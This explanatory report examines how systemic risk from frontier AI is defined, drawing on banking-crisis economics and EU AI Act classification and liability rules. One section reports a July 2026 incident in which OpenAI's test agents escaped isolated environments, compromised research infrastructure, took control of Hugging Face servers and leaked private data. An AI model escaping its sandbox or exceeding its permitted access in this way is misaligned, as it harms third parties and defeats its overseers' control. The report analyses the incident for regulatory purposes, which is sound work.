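# Defining systemic risk from frontier AI, and the limits of product-safety categories

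## What "systemic risk" and "general-purpose AI" mean

Systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its parts. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises. Lawmakers have since applied the term to artificial intelligence, where it means the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the companies that develop such models.

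Older safety rules for technology mostly depend on what a product is and what its maker sells it for, so toys and medical devices have different rules. General-purpose AI is hard to regulate this way because the same model can draft a contract and repair software, and its developer may not know who is using it for what. Legislators and researchers have therefore written separate definitions of what could go wrong on a large scale, and the definitions do not agree.

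### Models, systems and the value chain

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training on text, images or other data, that turns an input into an output. Most people cannot use a model until someone builds it into an AI system by adding a screen to type into, a set of instructions and perhaps a connection to a database. The AI Act does not define "model" on its own, but it defines most of the related terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into a variety of further systems. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but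 the European Commission considers that the definitions of system and general-purpose model cover them.

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applications and sells the tool to employers. A bank builds the same model into an assistant that summarises loan applications for its staff. Under the Act, the company that trained the model is its provider. The software firm is a downstream provider because it integrates the model into its own system, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The bank is both a downstream provider and a deployer. The value chain is the whole sequence from the model's developer to the recruiter and the loan officer.

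If the model rates people with foreign-sounding names slightly lower, both products inherit the fault. The recruiter notices a few odd rankings and the loan officer a few odd summaries, but neither has any reason to connect the two. Only the model's developer is in a position to see both. A fault in the software firm's own ranking formula would have stayed in the recruitment tool. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes this pattern on a larger scale, with biased outputs from one leading model reaching hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

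Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly refusing 1,000 borrowers, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly refusing 10 million. Multiplying probability by severity gives 100 expected refusals for each. Most people who worry about systemic risk would still treat the two faults differently, because only the second could disrupt lending as a whole.

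### The term in finance

Banks lend to one another and hold deposits with one another, so the failure of one can leave another short of money. The standard example is the Great Depression, described in *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008). After the stock market crash of October 1929, depositors rushed to withdraw cash, but banks keep only a small fraction of deposits on hand. About two thousand American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Economists disagree about how many failed because other banks had failed. Schwarcz cites Gary Richardson's estimate of between a third and a half, as well as the opposing view of Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason that most failed because of their own weaknesses.

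One of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, from Kaufman and Scott's *What Is Systemic Risk* (2003), is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. Kaufman and Scott found that people used the phrase for several kinds of event. In a macroshock, one large blow hits most of the economy at almost the same time. In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything), B defaults on Bank C, and so on. In a common shock, one bank fails and investors withdraw their money from banks with similar holdings, though no bank directly brings down another.

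Kaufman had earlier described the chain reaction as a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit that wording to Schwarcz and date it to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but Schwarcz was quoting Kaufman's text from the 1990s. Schwarcz's own working definition adds an effect on the wider economy. It requires an economic shock to set off a chain of failures or significant losses, and the chain to make capital more expensive or scarcer.

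The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system as a whole. Its current text, amended in 2019, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy" and for the working of the internal market. This definition leaves out the mechanism, such as a shock or a chain of events, and instead depends on what a disruption could do to the economy outside finance.

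### A default among four banks

This example of the chain reaction uses invented figures, in millions of euros, and the method Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. Bank A owes money to B, B owes C, C owes D, and D owes only its depositors. Each bank pays what it owes or, if it can't, everything it has. Bank A then loses 50 when its own loans go bad.

| Bank | Assets before | Debts | Capital | Loss that reaches it | Outcome |
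|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 100 | 10 | 50 | Fails, repays 60 |
| B | 150 | 120 | 30 | 40 | Fails, repays 110 |
| C | 160 | 152 | 8 | 10 | Fails, repays 150 |
| D | 202 | 182 | 20 | 2 | Survives with capital of 18 |

Bank A has 60 left and owes 100, so B loses 40. B's capital absorbs 30 of that loss and the remaining 10 passes to C, whose capital absorbs 8, leaving a loss of 2 for D. We can calculate these losses in order because the debts run in one direction. Real banks owe one another in circles. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) points out that the value of a bank's claims then depends on what its debtors can pay, which depends on what their own debtors can pay. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) sets out Eisenberg and Noe's procedure for handling this. The procedure starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, finds the banks that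 cannot, recalculates the payments with those banks in default, and repeats until no new bank fails.

How far a failure spreads and how much damage it does are separate quantities. Three of the four banks failed, but the total loss was still 50, of which the banks' capital absorbed 10, 30, 8 and 2. If B had borrowed 105 rather than 120, its capital would have been 45, enough to survive the loss of 40. Only A would have failed, and the total loss would still have been 50. In this simple version, failures pass losses on without adding to them. Real bankruptcies do add to them, through legal costs and hurried sales.

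Actual chains of this sort seem to be rare. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected every creditor, so none of those banks lost anything. Kaufman and Scott cite an estimate by congressional committee staff that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and that none would have if creditors had lost ten cents. They also cite a simulation by Craig Furfine, who used American banks' exposures to one another in early 1998. At a loss rate of 40 percent, the failure of the largest interbank borrower caused between two and six other banks to fail, which together held less than 1 percent of bank assets.

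These figures come from before the 2008 crisis and count only direct losses on loans between banks, which leaves out much of the danger. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default in 1998, the Federal Reserve feared that its trading partners would all rush to close hundreds of billions of dollars in trades at once, at collapsing prices. Schwarcz attributes the danger to the size of the fund's exposures. So the evidence counts against the domino picture of systemic risk, in which one bank's failure causes the next, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that banks can fail together.

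### Spread and size

The term "systemic risk" now covers both failures that spread through connections and harms that are simply very large. Economists drew a related distinction long before the term was applied to AI. In *Systemic Risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank, De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) call contagion the narrow sense of the term, while their broad sense also includes severe shocks that hit many institutions at once. They thought the distinction mattered because the remedies differ. A central bank can stop contagion early with an emergency loan to one bank, but a shock to the whole economy normally calls for broader measures. They also acknowledged that most tests of past crises could not distinguish between the two.

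The AI example of the two products belongs with spread, but the recruitment tool's failure did not cause the loan assistant's. Both went wrong because they contain the same model, which is closer to Kaufman and Scott's common shock. A domino effect would need a link between the products, for instance if the bank's assistant relied on employment records that the recruitment tool had shaped. The financial arithmetic is also a poor guide to AI, because each of the four banks that absorbed part of the loss left less for the next one, while every product that uses a model receives its faults in full. Even for the thousandth product, only checks by the people downstream will reduce the harm.

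Harm can also be large without a fault spreading from one AI product to another. For example, one person could use one model to help make a biological weapon. The European Commission has this kind of case in mind when it explains systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" and gives lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example.

A developer who wants to know whether a fault will spread has to find out who has built what on the model, whether those firms could switch to another, and how fast a correction would reach them. Testing the model in isolation reveals none of this. Assessing the weapon risk mostly involves testing the model before release, and knowing its downstream products would add little. A model can also pose one risk without the other. A mediocre model used in thousands of hospital systems may have no dangerous capability and still be able to do damage in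 all of them at once. If only a dozen researchers can use a highly capable model, it may have dangerous capabilities, but its faults would not spread widely.

Hacker and colleagues object to any definition that rests only on what a single advanced model can do, arguing that research on finance has looked for decades at how the parts of a system interact. They have a point about the research, but the EU's financial definition doesn't mention interaction either, so the AI Act is not the first law to judge systemic risk by its consequences. Article 3(65) of the Act covers some of both consequences and interaction, since it requires a significant impact and the ability to propagate across the value chain. Schwarcz's warning is more useful here, that "systemic" should not become a label politicians attach afterwards to any large failure. If the word only means "very bad", it doesn't help a developer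 decide what to examine beforehand.

### What a taxonomy of risks is for

Even a good definition does not give a developer a list of risks to check. That requires a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts risks into kinds. Its most obvious use is to find risks that people would otherwise miss. Hacker and colleagues, for example, sort AI systemic risks by the level at which they arise: a single widely used model, several models that fail in similar ways, a model built into a large online platform, or a model built into an institution such as a police force or a bank. The second category prompts a company that tests only its own model to consider whether several models could fail together, which it probably would not do otherwise.

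Sorting faults by where they enter the value chain also shows each company which ones it is responsible for finding. In the hiring and lending example, the developer can test the model for bias across many kinds of text, but only the software firm can test the ranking formula it added. The kind of risk also determines the test. A bank regulator looks for chain reactions by comparing what each bank has lent to the others with its capital, and for common shocks by comparing what the banks hold.

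Any such scheme should, first of all, have a place for every serious risk. The four levels work well for faults in models that many people rely on. A lone weapon-maker doesn't fit easily into any of them, although the same authors also list the scale of the expected damage among their criteria, which would cover this case. The categories can also overlap. For example, a biased model used by police forces across a country belongs under both "single model" and "institution". Two teams may then assess the same risk, or each may leave it to the other. Some overlap does no harm if the scheme explicitly classifies each risk in several ways, as the EU's Code of Practice does by type, nature and source.

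Usability is harder to achieve than either. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the economist John Taylor asked whether regulators could use the financial term to identify, in advance, the firms whose failure would do great economic damage. He concluded that the term was still as vague as it had been six years earlier, when Kaufman and Scott complained of its ambiguity. Similarly, a list of AI risks whose only entry is "harm to society" would cover everything without any overlap between categories, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide which tests to run.

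## How product-safety law classifies AI, and what it misses

Product-safety law has categories that engineers can use. A company that makes infusion pumps knows they are medical devices, so it can look up the rules for medical devices and test its pumps against them before selling any. The AI Act takes the same approach to many AI systems. It defines high-risk AI systems, which belong to certain regulated products or serve certain listed uses, and their providers must meet a long set of requirements. The Act classifies models with systemic risk separately, based on what they can do.

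### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product.

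A safety component is a part that protects people or property from danger, or whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the EU's definition in July 2026. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, a program that sends empty cabins to busy floors is a convenience, while a program that decides when the doors may open is a safety component. A product also stays out of the class if it needs an outside check only for something unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

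Annex I has two sections, which lead to different duties. For Section A products, including medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product's own law. For Section B products, including aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into the law for that sector. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. If an industrial robot uses AI to stop its arm when a person comes near, the AI is still high-risk, but the detailed requirements will be in the EU's Machinery Regulation once the Commission has added them.

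The other route, through Annex III, doesn't depend on a regulated product. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas: recruitment and the management of workers, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The earlier example, a tool that ranks job applications, falls under recruitment.

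The classification of the bank's loan assistant is less clear. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. A bank could argue that summarising applications is preparation. That argument would fail if the assistant profiles applicants, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them, because the exemption never covers profiling. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasons and register the system.

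### Intended purpose and conformity assessment

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider supplies it. Authorities determine this from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Face-matching software is high-risk if its provider sells it to the police for identifying suspects in a crowd, but normally isn't if the provider sells it for sorting holiday photographs, even if the code is identical.

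The Act also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for predictable uses that the provider did not intend. The provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when managing the system's risks. But misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, as the European Commission points out, so the prospect of misuse does not normally make a system high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security against attack. For a Section A product, the AI requirements become part of the check that the product law already requires. A notified body, an independent testing organisation with official approval, often carries out this check. Some manufacturers may still check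 their own products if the product law allows it and they follow official technical standards that also cover all the AI requirements. For Annex III systems, providers generally do the check themselves, and the Act currently involves notified bodies only for biometric systems.

None of these requirements applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Legal 500 notes that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

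Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2031. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The product laws have a long record with pumps and lifts, but there is no record yet of how the AI requirements work in practice.

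### What the Product Liability Directive compensates

The high-risk rules aim to prevent harm. After harm has occurred, the injured person may be able to claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which the EU rewrote in 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. They can claim only for certain kinds of damage:

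| Damage | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Yes, unless the victim uses the data for work |
| Purely financial loss, such as a wrongly refused loan | No |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy | No, unless it also causes damage of a kind that qualifies |
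| Losses of a company or public body | No, only natural persons can claim |

By this measure, a robot vacuum cleaner that trips one person and breaks their wrist causes damage, but a fault that leads to ten million loans being wrongly refused may not. Victims of discrimination can use other laws, but they would probably have to sue the bank or the employer rather than the company whose model was at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which expressly included protecting fundamental rights in the care that companies owe to others. The EU abandoned that proposal in early 2025.

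The directive still has some advantages for dealing with AI. Unlike the high-risk class, it has no list of sensitive uses, and it covers how people can reasonably be expected to use a product as well as how the manufacturer intended it to be used. An ordinary chatbot could therefore be a defective product even if it is not a high-risk system.

### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council (which represents the member states) and the European Parliament were working on their amendments. The Council wanted to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways. Parliament preferred separate duties for the developers of the underlying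 models, however those models were used.

The final text is closer to Parliament's approach. It contains a chapter on general-purpose models, with further duties for those with systemic risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. Lawmakers kept the original scheme and added the model rules beside it, so a company can be subject to both, one or neither.

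### Diagnostic software

Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to build software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, and sells it to hospitals. The software is a medical device because its purpose is diagnosis, and EU law requires a notified body to check most diagnostic software. It meets both conditions of the Annex I route, so it is high-risk.

The scheme works well here because everyone involved knows what counts as a failure. The company can run the software on 1,000 X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is certain, including 50 with tumours, and count the tumours it misses and the healthy patients it flags. It can repeat the test for older patients or a different make of scanner. The notified body can compare the results with radiologists' performance, and the hospital can decide whether a doctor should also read every image.

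The company didn't train the model, so it also needs help from the developer. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Suppliers of some free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, but developers of general-purpose models are not. If a defect causes the software to miss a tumour and the patient's condition worsens as a result, the patient can claim under the Product Liability Directive.

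### A chatbot for everything

A general chatbot is much harder to classify. Suppose a provider offers one to the public for writing, research and other tasks. It isn't part of a product in Annex I, and the provider doesn't sell it for any use in Annex III. On a simple reading of the Act, it is not high-risk, and the provider has only lighter duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places this disclosure duty in a "limited risk" tier.

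The European Commission reads the Act more strictly in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. Excluding a use such as ranking job applicants in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising showed its chatbot doing it. The guidelines are not binding and may still change, but on this reading a provider could no longer easily avoid the high-risk class by calling its system "general-purpose".

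A provider could still keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials. Most would probably prefer this to meeting the requirements for recruitment, policing and migration together. But if an employer pastes 200 applications into the chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer has arguably changed the system's purpose. Under Article 25, it may take over the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment, for a system that it did not build and can't inspect. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access. The Omnibus exempts it from that duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the exclusion that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class can also leave the employer without help.

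Annex III leaves out many important uses. Millions of people might ask a chatbot about chest pain or a pension, even though nobody sold it to them as a medical device or a financial adviser. Someone who uses it privately isn't a deployer under the Act. If the chatbot regularly gives bad advice about chest pain, the high-risk rules may not require anyone to look for the problem.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

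In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

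The agents were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but they reached the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gaining full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also entered an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

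Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, and they were still extending their access to OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, describes several earlier warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

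The research model fell outside the Act's high-risk categories. It wasn't part of a product listed in Annex I. Annex III covers critical digital infrastructure, but only AI systems that serve as safety components in running it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had planned an isolated test. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help Hugging Face either, because OpenAI had put no product on the market and the directive compensates only individuals, not companies.

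Laws on computer crime and negligence might still apply, but they mostly settle who is responsible after an intrusion and don't give developers a list of things to test beforehand. If OpenAI had later sold the same model as a programming assistant, the sale alone would not have made it high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use.

### The arguments against relying on product categories

Critics object to classifying AI by product or use for several reasons, and the remedies differ. If the law covers a company but leaves out a harm, lawmakers can add that harm to the list of harms it covers. Adding to the list won't help if the law already recognises the harm but does not apply to the company or to the relevant stage of its work.

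The most common objection is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Kierans and colleagues contrast high-risk systems, which are dangerous in specific applications, with general-purpose models, whose capabilities can be a threat whatever their intended use. The objection is weaker for the uses in Annex III, because a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a model has a specific purpose and must meet the requirements for it. It is stronger for a chatbot that people use directly. The Commission could treat such a chatbot as intended for every high-risk use, but the requirements would then be hard to apply. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and nobody can say what level is appropriate for marking exams, pricing insurance and assessing asylum claims at once.

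Shared faults, like the one in the hiring and lending example, are also hard to find through separate conformity assessments. Suppose 500 firms use the same model to help decide on applications, and it lowers the approval rate for one group of applicants from 50 to 49 percent. If each firm receives 2,000 applications from this group a year, it approves about 20 too few. Chance alone typically moves a firm's approvals by about 22 in either direction (the standard deviation, √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so a firm that only watches its own approvals is unlikely to notice. The fault would be easy to see in the combined figures for all 500 firms, where the shortfall is 10,000 approvals and chance would typically account for only about 500.

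A careful firm could still find the fault alone by submitting thousands of invented applications twice, changing only the name. The Act's requirements on bias in training and test data give it a reason to try. But different authorities may supervise the bank and the recruiter, so two reports of the same fault could go to different offices. The Omnibus partly addresses this by giving the EU's AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities generally still supervise products that unrelated firms build on the model. The weakness in this example is that the firms assess their products one at a time, even though the harm is on the list and all 500 firms are within the law's scope.

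Another criticism is that product law protects individuals and their belongings but not institutions. This is true of the Product Liability Directive but only partly true of the AI Act, which also aims to protect democracy and the rule of law. Annex III of the Act includes systems that help judges and systems meant to influence how people vote.

The main gap is harms that don't come from a listed use. Suppose thousands of investors use AI agents to trade shares, and the agents all sell at the same moment because they share a model. Annex III covers credit and some insurance, but not trading. The Commission has the power to add uses, so it could add trading. Now suppose residents use chatbots to write 100,000 objections to a planning office, which can no longer work as a result. It would be harder to find a use to list here, because each letter is legal and helping someone write a letter is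 hardly a high-risk purpose.

Misuse by third parties is a more serious problem for the scheme. Someone who uses a chatbot to help make a poison causes a harm that every safety law recognises, but that use doesn't make the chatbot high-risk, because the provider never intended it. For many products this is reasonable. The law punishes people who stab others, not the makers of kitchen knives, because a knife attack is limited in scale and the police can usually find the attacker. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the harm might not be limited and the person might not be found. Kierans and colleagues prefer nuclear law's approach, under which a plant's operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if the plant's security was inadequate.

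The Omnibus shows that EU lawmakers can make providers responsible for misuse. It bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, even if the provider never intended this, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. This approach works for harms that lawmakers can describe precisely in advance, but it would be hard to write a separate ban for every way of misusing a chatbot. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk are broader, but they apply only to developers of the most advanced models. The use of a smaller model to defraud pensioners may fall outside both the high-risk scheme and those duties.

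Finally, product law normally applies only once a product goes on the market, but a model can do harm before then. Kierans and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could escape its developer's control or be stolen during development, and that companies might use their most advanced systems internally for long periods. The Hugging Face intrusion confirmed part of this warning, though it did far less damage than the catastrophes they had in mind.

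Adding harms to a list would not close this gap, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models may have the same gap. Those rules apply to providers that put a model on the EU market. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, they should not apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether a test is still purely internal after the agents have entered another company's servers. A developer that plans to release a model has a reason to assess it early, but the legal duty is much weaker for a research model that will never go on sale.

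### The case for sectoral rules

Supporters of sectoral rules can answer that a model's output does harm only in a particular setting. "Give 50 milligrams" is harmless in a novel but could be fatal in a hospital's prescribing software. An error rate of 2 percent would be excellent for film recommendations but terrible for a system that controls lift doors. Anyone who tests the model alone has to guess how people will use it, and will probably set standards that are too strict for some uses and too loose for others.

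The firms that build products on the model also know things that its developer doesn't. A maker of diagnostic software knows which scanners hospitals use, how tired the night staff are and what happens if the software fails. Regulators have useful experience too, since medical regulators have collected reports of device failures for decades and aviation regulators know how to examine software that must not fail. Kierans and colleagues want more duties for model developers, but they also describe aviation's requirements for documentation and outside checks as an example for AI to follow. They cite research by Rismani and colleagues in which methods from aviation and medical devices found hazards in machine-learning systems, although the methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

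EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument in 2026. They moved machinery to Section B because of the "specific nature" of the sector, and required the new machinery rules to give the same level of protection as the AI Act. They also told the Commission to identify cases in which a Section A product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that manufacturers don't have to duplicate work. The EU gives less paperwork and lower costs as reasons for these changes, so the changes are not strong evidence that sectoral rules are safer. The regulation that made them is also partly a response to delays in setting up the authorities and writing the standards. Machinery inspectors who know a lot about robot arms may still have little experience with how language models fail.

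The case for regulating AI by sector is convincing for diagnostic software, but it leaves open who should deal with a fault in the underlying model. A medical regulator can keep a device off the market, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and only the developer can retrain one. The regulator would have to trace the fault to the model and then persuade the Commission or the developer to act for the sake of products outside the medical sector.

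The case also depends on there being a downstream firm that knows the setting. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no such firm to rely on. Hugging Face was not a customer in any relevant sense, and before July 2026 no sectoral authority had a reason to examine the model that broke into its servers.

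## The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of sector. Since August 2025, every provider of these models has had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models classified as having systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk and Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are classified as having it, but the definition and the classification rules don't match perfectly.

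### The conditions in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they are at least equal to those that the most advanced models have shown. This definition ranks capabilities relative to other models and doesn't measure how dangerous they are. If the most advanced models could do nothing dangerous, their capabilities would still count as high-impact, and only the other conditions for systemic risk would exclude them.

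A risk can affect the Union market because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider can't wait for an accident before treating a risk as systemic.

The condition about spreading also concerns what could happen. A model that can help make a biological weapon passes that ability on to every product that firms build on it, unless the provider or the downstream firm blocks it. This is true even in the earlier example of one person using one model, where nothing seems to spread from product to product. On this view, almost any popular model meets the condition.

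The biased model in the hiring and lending example probably meets it too, and wrongly refusing people loans and jobs plausibly affects the market. The bias is much less clearly specific to high-impact capabilities, since a far weaker model could have the same fault. Much of the disagreement about the definition is over the word "specific".

### The examples in recital 110

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page contains the lawmakers' own examples. Recitals help courts and authorities to interpret a law but don't create duties themselves. This one begins with major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified:

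- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that don't follow human intentions
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy
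- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

Only the last of these resembles the chain of bank failures the term came from. The list also mixes harms, such as discrimination, with abilities and behaviours that might lead to harm, such as self-copying. The EU's Code of Practice later separated the two.

The recital also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. It lists other influences, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Two providers could therefore train identical models and create different risks. One might offer its model only through a website, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The other might publish the model's parameters, the numbers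 that make it up, after which nobody could recall them. Both models would get the same result under the Act's best-known test for systemic risk, which measures the amount of computation used in training.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The provider or the Commission should use suitable tools, including benchmarks, to evaluate whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one addition or multiplication.

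Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the computer does roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. The first and last models in the table are invented. The middle one is a Llama 3 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Digital Magazin's *Neu* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for this model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

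| Model | Parameters in use for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Model with 600 billion parameters that uses only a few at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The medium-sized model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The last model is larger than Llama 3 405B but takes less than a tenth of the computation to train, because each token passes through only a small part of the model.

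The formula covers only the main training run. According to Mishcon de Reya's text of *Recital 111*, the total should also include other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as producing artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour). If the developer of the medium-sized model used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to produce artificial data and 1 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

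A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the recitals' reasoning that developers should know in advance because they have to allocate computing power long before training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify the office when they commit resources to the main training run. It also calls for clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

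### Exceptions in both directions

Under Article 52, a provider whose model is above the computation threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the provider to show this from the model's capabilities. A company that used a vast amount of computation to train a model with mediocre capabilities would have a good case.

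The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It then considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but must give reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* adds that the Commission may designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required.

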